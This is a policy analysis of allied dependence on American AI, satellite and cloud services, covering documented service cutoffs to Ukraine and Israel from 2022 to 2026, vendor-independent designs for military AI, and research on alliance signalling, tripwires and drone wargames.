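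According to the same investigation, the contract also has a secret warning system. If a foreign court makes one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must signal this with a small payment based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. If the report is right, Israel was worried about laws like the CLOUD Act and did not expect a contract to override them.

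The ban on suspension deals with a real danger. Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, disabled some services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after finding evidence that the unit had broken its terms. Gupta wants standard contract clauses that bar suppliers from withdrawing service during a war and require them to tell customers when a model's accuracy or abilities change.

Such a clause binds the company but not its government. If the American government ordered Google to stop, Google would have to break either American law or its contract, and it would almost certainly break the contract. Israel might then win damages, but they would be of little use in the middle of a war. The clause therefore protects a customer better against protests by the supplier's employees than against an order from the White House.

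### Keeping decisions in the state's hands

Engineers can also design the system so that losing one supplier does less harm. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the Anthropic dispute to argue for this approach. They define decision sovereignty as a state's authority over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when to change versions, what the system must refuse, what it records, and who gives final approval.

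On this view, a person in the loop is not enough, because an officer may approve every strike and still have little control if a foreign company's model determines which options appear on the screen. Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can gain this influence, none of which requires bad intentions: setting usage rules, changing versions, threatening to withdraw the system, keeping the model's workings hidden, and getting officers used to expecting whatever the product happens to offer.

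Their design puts the supplier's model in the middle of a system that the state owns. It works roughly like this:

1. The state's software labels incoming data with its source and reliability.
2. One or more models analyse the data and return results in a common format, never as commands.
3. The state's software decides which model to use, what to do if that model fails, and when to ask a more senior person.
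4. A separate set of checks applies national rules, such as a ban on certain targets.
5. An authorised person decides whether to act.
6. The system records the model, its version, the rules that applied and what people did, so that staff can investigate mistakes or return to an earlier version.

Because the rules are outside the model, the state can replace the model without rewriting them. Wei and Shu add that allies could use different models as long as they had compatible ways to exchange data, restrictions and approvals. They propose testing any purchase by asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

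A ministry could express this test in numbers. Suppose a headquarters analyses 1,000 images a day with its main model and 600 with a weaker backup. If it needs three days to install the backup, it will analyse 4,200 images in the first ten days after a cutoff instead of the usual 10,000. If the backup is already installed and the staff have practised with it, it will analyse 6,000. The ministry can then decide whether its forces could fight with either number of analysed images.

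Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and present no experiment, working system or case of an army that replaced its model this way. They do not disclose how their own version, the "Energetic Paradigm", works, and Shu works at an institute named after it. Their definitions are still useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether the design works under pressure.

Swapping models is also hard because a rule that worked with the old model may let through more errors with the new one. Suppose a national rule accepts a target only if the model is at least 90 per cent confident. With the old model, 5 in every 100 accepted targets might be wrong. If the new model is more overconfident, 20 in 100 might be wrong at the same threshold. Staff therefore have to test each replacement and adjust the rules before they need it.

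The design protects mainly against losing a model or having it change unexpectedly. The state's own software still needs chips, servers, communications, recent images and skilled people to maintain it. Wei and Shu mention disruption of cloud services and communications only as a subject for later research.

Their test is also for the loss of a single supplier, which suits the United States better than its allies. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI because both are subject to the US government, which wanted the replacement to work. An ally that switched from one American company to another would still be exposed to an order from Washington, so its defence ministry should rehearse losing every American supplier on the same day.

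## What happened when access was cut, 2022 to 2026

Between September 2022 and November 2026, foreign users lost some or all of an American satellite, intelligence, cloud or AI service in at least seven publicly known cases. Four cases involved Ukraine and one involved Israel, neither of which has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. In the other two, treaty allies lost AI models or early access to them, which mattered to civilian and security agencies, but no weapon stopped working.

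| Case | Who lost access | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starlink, September 2022** | Ukraine | Elon Musk, according to Reuters' sources | Unknown |
| **Intelligence sharing, March 2025** | Ukraine | US government | About a week |
| **Microsoft cloud and AI services, September 2025** | An Israeli military unit | Microsoft | No announced end |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026** | Foreign nationals, including allies' | US government | 18 days |
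| **Early testing of Mythos 5.1, September 2026** | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic controlled the access | One release |
| **Starshield, October 2026** | Ukraine | Disputed | 11 days |
| **Starshield, November 2026** | Ukraine | Disputed | At least 16 days, later only over occupied territory |

### Starlink around Kherson

In late September 2022 Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a southern city under Russian occupation. They communicated through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people interviewed by Reuters (Mint, *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*). Staff then switched off at least a hundred terminals, some further east in Donetsk province.

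Ukrainian troops learned that access had been cut when their connections failed. Surveillance drones went dark, and long-range artillery that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the blackout stopped Ukrainian forces from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson.

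Reuters could not establish the exact date, the length of the outage or Musk's reason. Its sources believed he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. The sources are anonymous, but people inside the company and people near the front describe the same event, which makes the report hard to dismiss.

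Musk has been open about a different decision from the same year, his refusal to activate Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea. *US says Trump didn't order curbs on Ukraine's access to SpaceX's Starshield*, by Sullivan, Milligan and Pashankar, quotes him as writing that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". An army can plan without a service if it knows in advance that the provider won't extend it, but the troops outside Beryslav had already planned an operation that relied on a service that then disappeared.

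Donors and an American aid contract paid for much of Ukraine's early Starlink service. In 2023 the Pentagon took over with its own contract and also began paying for Starshield, SpaceX's military version. It started with 500 Starshield terminals and expanded to 3,000 in August 2024. American senators later wrote that Starshield was meant partly to give the military more reliable communications under government control.

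### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The US government ordered the next cutoff openly. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. Trump paused military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence. Ukraine also lost access to a US government portal for commercial satellite images. It had been getting images from the satellite company Maxar through the US government's account, so it lost that access even though Maxar had not cut ties with Ukraine.

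American officials were open about the purpose of the pause. Ratcliffe said that Trump had doubted whether Zelensky was committed to peace talks. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire at talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, and the United States resumed intelligence sharing and aid.

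The military effect of the pause is hard to measure. During those same days, Russian troops drove the Ukrainians out of most of the territory they still held in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's position there was already failing because Russian drones had made its main supply road very dangerous. The pause probably made the retreat worse, but Ukraine might well have lost the ground anyway.

This is the best-documented case of a patron using a cutoff to extract a concession. Washington withheld the service until Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire, then restored it. Ukraine gave up fairly little, because the ceasefire depended on Russia accepting it too, and Russia did not.

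### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence for parts of the story. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said its terms of service forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

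Microsoft made this decision over a customer's conduct, and the US government announced no part in it. The company told Israeli officials before it told the public, but the unit had already had seven weeks' notice from the newspaper story. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said that the military had lost no operational capability. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had time to copy its files and another large supplier to take them.

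### An export order that covered allies

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. It reportedly refused Britain an exemption, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The government eased the order for American organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June.

A ban on foreign nationals reaches further than a ban on foreign countries because it also covers foreigners in the United States. American export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. A German engineer in Boston can therefore need permission, just as a ministry in Berlin does. This is probably why American organisations needed relief from the ban. They got it after two weeks, and the allies got it four days later.

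ENISA helps EU countries defend their networks and has no weapons, so the order took away an analyst's tool rather than part of a defence system. An agency like this can usually work more slowly for 18 days, but a headquarters that had built its targeting around the same models could not count on an enemy waiting that long.

The order is still the most important of the seven cases for treaty allies, because it did not depend on anything a particular ally had done. In the simple model of buying and building, the danger is greatest in a war where the patron's and the ally's interests diverge, but an order that covers every foreigner can come even when relations are good. Britain reportedly received no exemption despite its unusually close intelligence ties with Washington, so loyalty may not protect an ally's access.

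Britain also lost a chance to prepare for a new AI model in September 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, and it relies on developers' cooperation to see models early. Early testing gives a government time to warn banks, hospitals and the people who run its own networks about what a new model can do.

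Anthropic decides who may test its unreleased models. If a developer leaves Britain's AI testing institute out to save time, the British government can negotiate with the company, but a better agreement will not help much if the US government wants the institute excluded.

### Drones that lost their pilots

Ukrainian units strap Starshield dishes to drones so that distant pilots can control them. Ordinary Starlink dishes stop working properly in vehicles moving faster than 70 kilometres an hour, but Starshield dishes had no such limit, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. On 13 October 2026, Starshield dishes began to disconnect above a certain speed, and drones fell out of the sky.

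Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said on his Telegram channel, as reported by the Hindustan Times, that nobody had warned the armed forces and that several missions had failed as a result. He put the speed limit at 160 kilometres an hour, but some units reported losing the link at 90.

A speed cap of 160 kilometres an hour affects some drones much more than others. Slow reconnaissance drones never fly that fast. A strike drone can stay under the cap and still hit a supply lorry, though Russian air defences have longer to shoot it down. An interceptor that has to chase its target becomes nearly useless. An ordinary Russian Shahed attack drone flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so a capped interceptor behind it would fall another 330 metres back every minute. The newer jet-powered Shaheds are much faster.

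Ukraine therefore lost part of its air defence during a period of heavy bombardment. According to a letter from senators published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Russia carried out nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October, and American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv reportedly struggled to reach their shelters during raids. Zelensky said that civilians died because interceptors could not do their job. Dimko Zhluktenko, a drone pilot and analyst in the Ukrainian forces, estimated the losses at tens of millions of dollars. Nobody has published a count of the Russian drones that got through because of the cap, so the human cost is uncertain.

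On 15 October, some Ukrainian officials thought the problem was over, but the Starlink dishes still disconnected at about 160 kilometres an hour. Full service returned on 24 October, Ravid (2026) reported that day in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*. Defence Minister Yevhen Khmara said the military had recorded stable connections at over 400 kilometres an hour, according to Antoniuk's (2026) *Ukraine disputes Musk's claims of Starlink misuse as military connectivity restored*.

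Ukraine responded mostly by calling Washington, because it had nothing as good to switch to. Starlink had 11,150 satellites, while its nearest competitor, Amazon Leo, had fewer than 400. Some drone teams used mobile phone networks, radio links that pass data from one device to the next, or the Israeli satellite company HiSky. HeadTopics' *Selenskyj*, a machine-written summary of a newspaper report and so a weak source, says all had clear drawbacks. Mobile networks, for instance, cover only small parts of the battlefield.

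Poland, a NATO ally, pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, but this gave it no control over how SpaceX ran the network. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked Elon Musk on X whether he was "playing politics" with his products again.

Russian forces had also been using Starlink until SpaceX cut them off in February 2026. CBS News credits the cutoff with helping Ukraine gain more than 150 square miles. Other factors affect how far a front moves, but both armies evidently suffered when they lost the service.

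### Who ordered the October limits?

Almost everyone who could have ordered the limits on Ukraine's Starshield service blamed someone else. On 14 October Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits on speed were up to the military and ultimately the president. Two American officials and a Western one then told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House, according to Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). They did not say who in the White House had decided. A senior Ukrainian official said that Washington had told Kyiv the same.

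Trump denied responsibility for the cutoff. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* quotes him telling reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." A few days later he said he would like to find out who it was.

By then The Wall Street Journal had a different account. Its sources said Musk gave the order himself, according to UNN's summary, *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). One of them said he had spoken to Trump beforehand, while some American officials insisted he had acted alone. People familiar with the matter also told CBS News that the decision was Musk's, and that he had first talked to administration officials several times to find out what the president thought (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

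Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive and that SpaceX could make such decisions under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also attributed the decision to the company, but conceded minutes later that a service under a military contract was "a different matter". SpaceX executives and defence officials privately told some lawmakers that the White House had ordered the slowdown, according to a CNN source cited in Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026). Other Trump officials told CNN that Musk "went rogue".

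These accounts are partly compatible. Someone in the White House could have let Musk and the Pentagon know that a slowdown would be welcome, and Musk could then have ordered it. The official denial, that no such request "was ever made by the president", does not cover his staff. SpaceX executives have a reason to blame the White House, whose officials have a reason to blame Musk. The defence officials who blamed the White House contradicted their own administration, which makes them somewhat more believable, although their account also clears the Pentagon.

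The name Starshield adds to the confusion because it refers both to some satellites that the US government owns and to a military-grade service that SpaceX sells over its own commercial satellites. Musk's statement seems to describe the government's satellites, but Ukraine uses the service, under a contract between SpaceX and the US government. Sullivan and colleagues cite a person familiar with the matter who said that SpaceX had limited the terminals' connections. The company therefore very probably made the technical change, whoever wanted it.

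American investigators have not established who slowed the service either. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate, calling it a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). In a letter of 20 November, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked Musk whether SpaceX had acted alone or on a government official's orders. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal found the company's reply of 16 November left key questions open and has asked for documents by 4 January 2027. If members of Congress with power over SpaceX's funding cannot find out who was responsible, a foreign defence ministry probably couldn't either.

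### The limits return

In November Ukraine reported the same cap again. An official said that the restrictions made 10 per cent of missions fail on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and all of them on the third, according to UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage* (2026). SpaceX replied that nothing had changed. A few days later Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said that the company had told Ukraine the limits were a technical problem, according to UNN's *Restrictions on Starshield’s operation in Ukraine*.

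Both statements can be true, since equipment can fail without anyone changing a setting. But the pattern looks more like a setting than a fault. The links failed at the same speed as in October. Zelensky said in an interview, summarised in UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*, that by late November the service worked normally over territory Ukraine held but still had the cap over territory Russia occupied. A random fault would be unlikely to follow that boundary. A mistake in the software that applies different rules to different areas could, so the pattern does not prove that the cap was intentional.

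The remaining cap mattered because Ukraine wants to shoot down drones before they reach its cities. Zelensky said it is often too late once they are over Ukrainian territory. Ukraine was intercepting about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*, but without a figure from before the cap, it is hard to tell how much damage the cap did. Asked who was responsible, Zelensky said that technically it was SpaceX, but that he did not know who was responsible politically.

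### Suspicion of pressure

Ukrainian officials suspect that Washington used Starshield as leverage. In October Trump wanted Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff complained to Ukrainian officials about the continuing attacks, and the cap appeared four days later. Military Times reported that American officials had also privately threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches. Warnings then failed to arrive before Russian attacks on 13 and 18 October. Ukrainian sources said American officials blamed the first failure on bad weather. The Pentagon said its policy on sharing intelligence had not changed.

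The cap returned about two days before Kushner and Witkoff met Vladimir Putin in Moscow on November 12. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times they thought the cap was meant to pressure Kyiv during the peace talks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026).

The suspicious timing is weaker evidence of deliberate pressure than it looks. Washington and Kyiv quarrelled through much of 2025 and 2026, so an accidental failure had a good chance of coinciding with a dispute. Ukraine also doesn't use Starlink for its long-range attacks on refineries, as Cybernews points out, so the cap could not have stopped them directly, though it could still have worked as a punishment. But in March 2025 American officials said what they wanted and took credit for the pause, whereas in October 2026 several were surprised by the limits and nobody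 publicly attached a demand to them.

Musk may also have had personal reasons. The people who spoke to CBS said he disliked the idea that his company was profiting from the war. When service returned on 24 October, he accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, which Kyiv denied. That complaint was about commercial Starlink, which Musk called a different system from Starshield. It therefore does not explain why the military dishes stopped working.

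### How often, and why

Only Ukraine's experience allows even a rough count. The intelligence pause lasted about 6 days, the October limits 11 and the November limits at least 16. Together they make 33 days, or about 2 per cent of the 1,736 days between the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022 and 26 November 2026. The 2022 outage would add an unknown number. All 33 days fell after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and they make up about 5 per cent of the days since. A Ukrainian planner who estimated the risk in 2024 from the record up to then would have put it much too low.

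Motives varied as much as methods did. Washington's motive in March 2025 is clear from US officials' statements. Microsoft's withdrawal was a confirmed company decision, made because it objected to what a customer was doing. The 2022 outage was very likely a company decision too, and Musk probably feared escalation, if Reuters' sources are right. The June 2026 order applied to foreigners in general, and nobody has established a motive for the Starshield limits. A government that worried only about a hostile president would have been prepared for only some of these cases.

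None of the seven cases involved a treaty ally losing a weapon or targeting program in combat. This is mildly reassuring for NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but during these years none of them fought a major war that Washington wanted to stop. Ukraine, which did fight such a war, had the most trouble.

A list of seven failures makes the service look less reliable than it was, because newspapers didn't report the ordinary days when thousands of allied units used American software, satellites and intelligence without interruption. But the list may also leave out slight degradations that users missed, or that they noticed and kept quiet about to avoid alarming their own troops. It also omits threats that worked, a problem Kinsella raised about arms shipments. If Kyiv had stopped attacking refineries in October because it feared losing its missile warnings, Washington would have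 got its way without cutting off any service.

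## What AI does to the credibility of a security guarantee

A treaty ally can usually manage for two weeks without a satellite link or a language model. Its government may worry more that a patron willing to cut off software would also stay out of a war. Some allies hope that a patron that shares its best military AI intends to keep its promise to defend them. In both cases, allies treat access to the technology as a signal of what the patron will do later. The credibility of that signal depends largely on how much the patron gives up to send it.

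### Tying hands and sinking costs

Because a patron can promise to fight without meaning it, the promise is more believable when the patron also does something an insincere patron would be unwilling to do. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) describes the two usual ways of doing this. Governments tie their hands by signing treaties and making bold public pledges, so that backing down would hurt them politically at home, a penalty political scientists call "audience costs". Governments also sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a garrison on the ally's soil.

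The difference matters once a war starts. Suppose that staying out of an ally's war would spare the patron 10 units of losses in lives and money. If staying out would also break a public pledge and lose the patron 12 units in votes and reputation, it does better to fight. A base that cost 12 units to build shows that the patron once cared enough to pay for it, but does not change the calculation, because that money is gone whether or not the patron fights.

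*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compared the two methods using data on nuclear weapons from 1950 to 2000. It treated a formal alliance with a nuclear state as tied hands, and nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's territory as a sunk cost. Allies of nuclear states were attacked less often, but stationing the weapons on their territory added no measurable protection. The authors' summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), lists 23 foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000, identified partly from declassified documents. Many host countries were never attacked, but the same was true of many countries without the weapons.

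Twenty-three deployments is a small sample, and a patron may have put its weapons where it expected trouble, which would hide some of their benefit. The finding about alliances has a similar weakness. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, points out that the danger of war influences which alliances states form, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of the alliance and the danger. When Campbell modelled the two together, alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression. That study covers defensive alliances in general, so it does not refute the result for nuclear patrons, but it is a reason to be less confident in that result.

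Both studies measure deterrence, but an ally's own confidence may depend on different things. DiGiuseppe and Shea looked at whether American allies rely on their treaties enough to spend less on their own forces. They argue that only allies that also receive other signals of support will do so, because not every alliance is reliable. The treaty may therefore account for most of the deterrent effect on an adversary while the ally still seeks further signals of support.

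### What a software sale signals

If nuclear bombs on an ally's soil add nothing measurable to a treaty, a software licence probably adds little as a signal. It costs the patron almost nothing, because an ally that buys a targeting system pays the patron's companies for it. The contract does not tie the patron's hands either, since it contains no promise to fight and the patron can usually stop the service.

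A free service is a better signal because the patron pays for it, as the Pentagon did for Ukraine's satellite links. But these payments fit awkwardly into the theory. A sunk cost is by definition already paid, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* discusses how to classify a government that commits itself to fixed costs over future years. The problem is clear with a monthly subscription, where each payment shows that the patron still cares that month, but the patron can skip the next one.

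A patron is more committed to an ally it depends on. If American headquarters relied on data from Polish radars and Norwegian underwater sensors to run their software, breaking with Poland or Norway would leave American forces partly blind. But a patron that could get the same data from its own satellites would lose little by breaking with the ally.

AI is also hard to show to an adversary. A satellite can photograph a tank battalion, but not a new version of a targeting program. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) explains that states normally make threats credible partly by revealing what they can do, and that the secrecy and opacity of AI make this especially difficult. A patron that demonstrates its software in detail may help the adversary defeat it. Allied officers, by contrast, use the software every day and can see how well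 it works and who controls it.

Lonergan thinks autonomy can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A weapon that will strike without waiting for a politician may make a threat more believable. But the adversary must also believe that it will be left alone if it behaves, and it can't be sure of that if nobody can call the weapon off. She offers these as propositions for others to test, and experiments so far cover only a few of them.

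### How much a tripwire is worth

Schelling wrote that the American garrison in Cold War Berlin could "die heroically, dramatically", and in a way that guaranteed the war would not stop there. Machines can't do this, but whether that makes them a poor substitute for troops depends on how well troops make a guarantee credible.

Tripwire forces, troops stationed abroad whose deaths are meant to draw their country into a war, probably work less well than Schelling supposed. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports two experiments in which Americans read about hypothetical attacks on their troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to want revenge more than they worried about their country's reputation. These results weaken the idea that public anger would leave a president no choice but to fight, though tripwires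 may still work because a president could decide to fight without much public pressure.

*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) objects instead that a small force barely affects the local balance. An attacker that expects to win before help arrives may accept the risk of a wider war. On this argument, a patron that sends troops should send enough to change the outcome of the battle.

"Trivial Tripwires?", by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, compares four ways of reassuring an ally: small tripwire forces, large fighting forces, brief demonstrations such as exercises, and forces kept offshore. According to Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, the evidence comes largely from surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. Countries felt safest with fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment.

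Mastro doubts that this result applies in Asia. She argues that a deployment's value as a tripwire depends on how much danger the troops are in, not on their number. Its fighting value depends on the enemy, so a force that would matter against one opponent may be negligible against China. She also rejects the assumption that brief operations carry little risk and therefore show little resolve, because in Asia they can be dangerous. The surveys measure how safe experts feel, which is evidence about assurance, not about whether Russia or China would attack.

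### When the patron loses a drone

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested how a patron responds to losing a machine instead of people. He divided 28 participants with military experience into seven teams and randomly assigned each team to one of two versions of a crisis. In the scenario, an American ally, Dakastan, has a territorial dispute with neighbouring Katunia, and a Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to prepare a plan for a senior commander.

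| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed military strikes** | None | All three |
| **Proposed sending forces to the wreck** | One, and only "if easy" | Two |
| **Typical response** | Diplomatic protest, fighter escorts, a show of force | Strikes on air defences or other military targets |

One participant joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. An Army colonel whose team had lost the crew said, "The gloves are off."

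Seven teams are a small sample, but the split was complete. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes whichever type of aircraft was involved, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

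Real governments have behaved similarly. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The drone was a large sunk cost, but its loss did not have the effect that a pilot's death might have had.

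This restraint could both help and hurt a dependent ally. Dakastan would be less likely to find itself in a war because of one missile. But if it had hoped that an attack on American forces would bring the United States in, the loss of a drone would not have done so. The teams' restraint had limits, however. Those that lost a drone worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that losing dozens of drones might well lead to a different response.

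The games tested only how Americans respond after a loss. An adversary that expects a mild response may be more willing to shoot, and Lin-Greenberg reports finding this in a separate wargame. More drones could therefore mean more incidents, each less likely to start a war than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Nobody knows whether the net effect over several years of confrontation would be a higher or lower risk of war.

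This applies only to drones that the patron operates. If Katunia had shot down a drone that Dakastan had bought, the United States would have lost nothing. Taiwan's Altius drones can sink landing craft, but losing them would give Washington no new reason to fight.

### The case for machines

Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg wrote *Rethinking Reassurance* when Poland wanted the United States to build a permanent base called Fort Trump. The paper argues that armed drones and ships with air defences could reassure allies in ways that a small garrison may not. A president who dislikes alliances might withdraw the garrison in a crisis, or do little after its soldiers died. Drones and ships put fewer Americans in danger, so allies might believe that Washington would leave them in place. These weapons can also help against Russian aircraft, which a token force cannot. Former senior Baltic officials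 told Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg that they wanted this kind of help as well as American "skin in the game".

They argue that a few drones and missile batteries may be a better signal than a few hundred soldiers who rotate in and out. They still call a permanent base the ideal signal, because it lasts, is hard to remove quickly and can fight.

Drones' advantage as a tripwire from being more likely than soldiers to stay in place is limited. Suppose an attack on drones is half as likely to bring the patron into the war as an attack on soldiers. Even if the drones were certain to stay, they would be the better tripwire only if the patron would withdraw its soldiers more than half the time. If the patron usually keeps its troops in place, the case for drones has to rest on what they can do in battle.

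Machines may also be less likely to stay than the argument assumes. The United States reportedly moved THAAD missile defences out of South Korea in early 2026 because it needed them for another war, apparently not because it feared for the crews. Missile defences are scarce and movable, and a patron that lends machines instead of risking its soldiers may want the machines back whenever it needs them more urgently elsewhere. Software can serve two theatres at once, but the satellites, analysts and missiles it depends on often cannot.

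The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The report concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with machines may not look like a weaker commitment. These conclusions are compatible, because allies may accept the replacement as a change in technology while an adversary notices that it can now attack without killing anyone.

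### Less time to consult

AI can also weaken a guarantee by speeding up a crisis. Allies make decisions slowly because each government has its own interests and voters. NATO members quarrelled over Suez in 1956 and over Iraq in 2003, and AI would not have settled either dispute. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI will leave them less time for such arguments. If software detects an enemy's mobile missile launchers preparing to leave their garrison, for example, the allies have only until the launchers scatter to settle any disagreement about whether to strike.

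In that example, faster detection gives the allies more time to talk. If the launchers need six hours to leave and human analysts take four hours to detect the move, the allies have two hours. If software detects it in ten minutes, they have almost six. The allies lose time when the enemy uses AI to move faster. If it can scatter the launchers in one hour, even instant detection leaves them only an hour. An alliance may therefore need good warning software just to keep the discussion time it has now, and an ally that loses the patron's warning data would have to join the discussion late.

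Alliance members may also disagree about whether to trust the software. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of respondents in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in Poland and 43 per cent in Turkey. These figures are old and cover the general public, and ministers and officers may think differently. But an alert that persuades American officials could fail to persuade Japanese officials, who may be unable to find out how the program produced it. An adversary could add to the confusion by blaming an attack on a faulty algorithm.

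Enemies can also try to weaken trust between allies. A deepfake, a realistic false video or recording, might show an American president mocking a treaty or an allied leader threatening to start a war. Lin-Greenberg expects such fakes to work best where leaders have already given their allies reason to doubt them. If a president has often questioned NATO, for example, a fake video of that president criticizing it is easy to believe. Governments could expose most fakes with a telephone call, but in a fast-moving crisis, checking may take an hour that the alliance needs to respond. There is little evidence so far on whether a deepfake has ever changed an alliance's decision.

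### The RAND wargame

RAND's game is the best-known attempt to play out a crisis at machine speed. It was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in a December 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region. American players launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the blockade's purpose, and it failed.

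China next used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

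Yuna Wong, who led the study, said of the first deaths in the wargame, "It was a different game after that" (RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming*, 2020). This fits Lin-Greenberg's results. Each Chinese attack on machines seemed safe, but together they led to one that killed people.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Fukuda's account gives more weight to two other causes: the Americans did not understand what China's AI was trying to do, and neither side thought destroying a machine was very serious. Humans on the Japanese and American side decided to sink the submarine, so slower machines might not have prevented it.

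In the Senkaku exercise, players changed how much autonomy their missile defences had in order to show resolve. They were tying their own hands, much as Schelling recommended giving up one's own ways out. China watched and took no action. A software setting may be a poor signal because the enemy can't easily see it and the owner can change it back a minute later.

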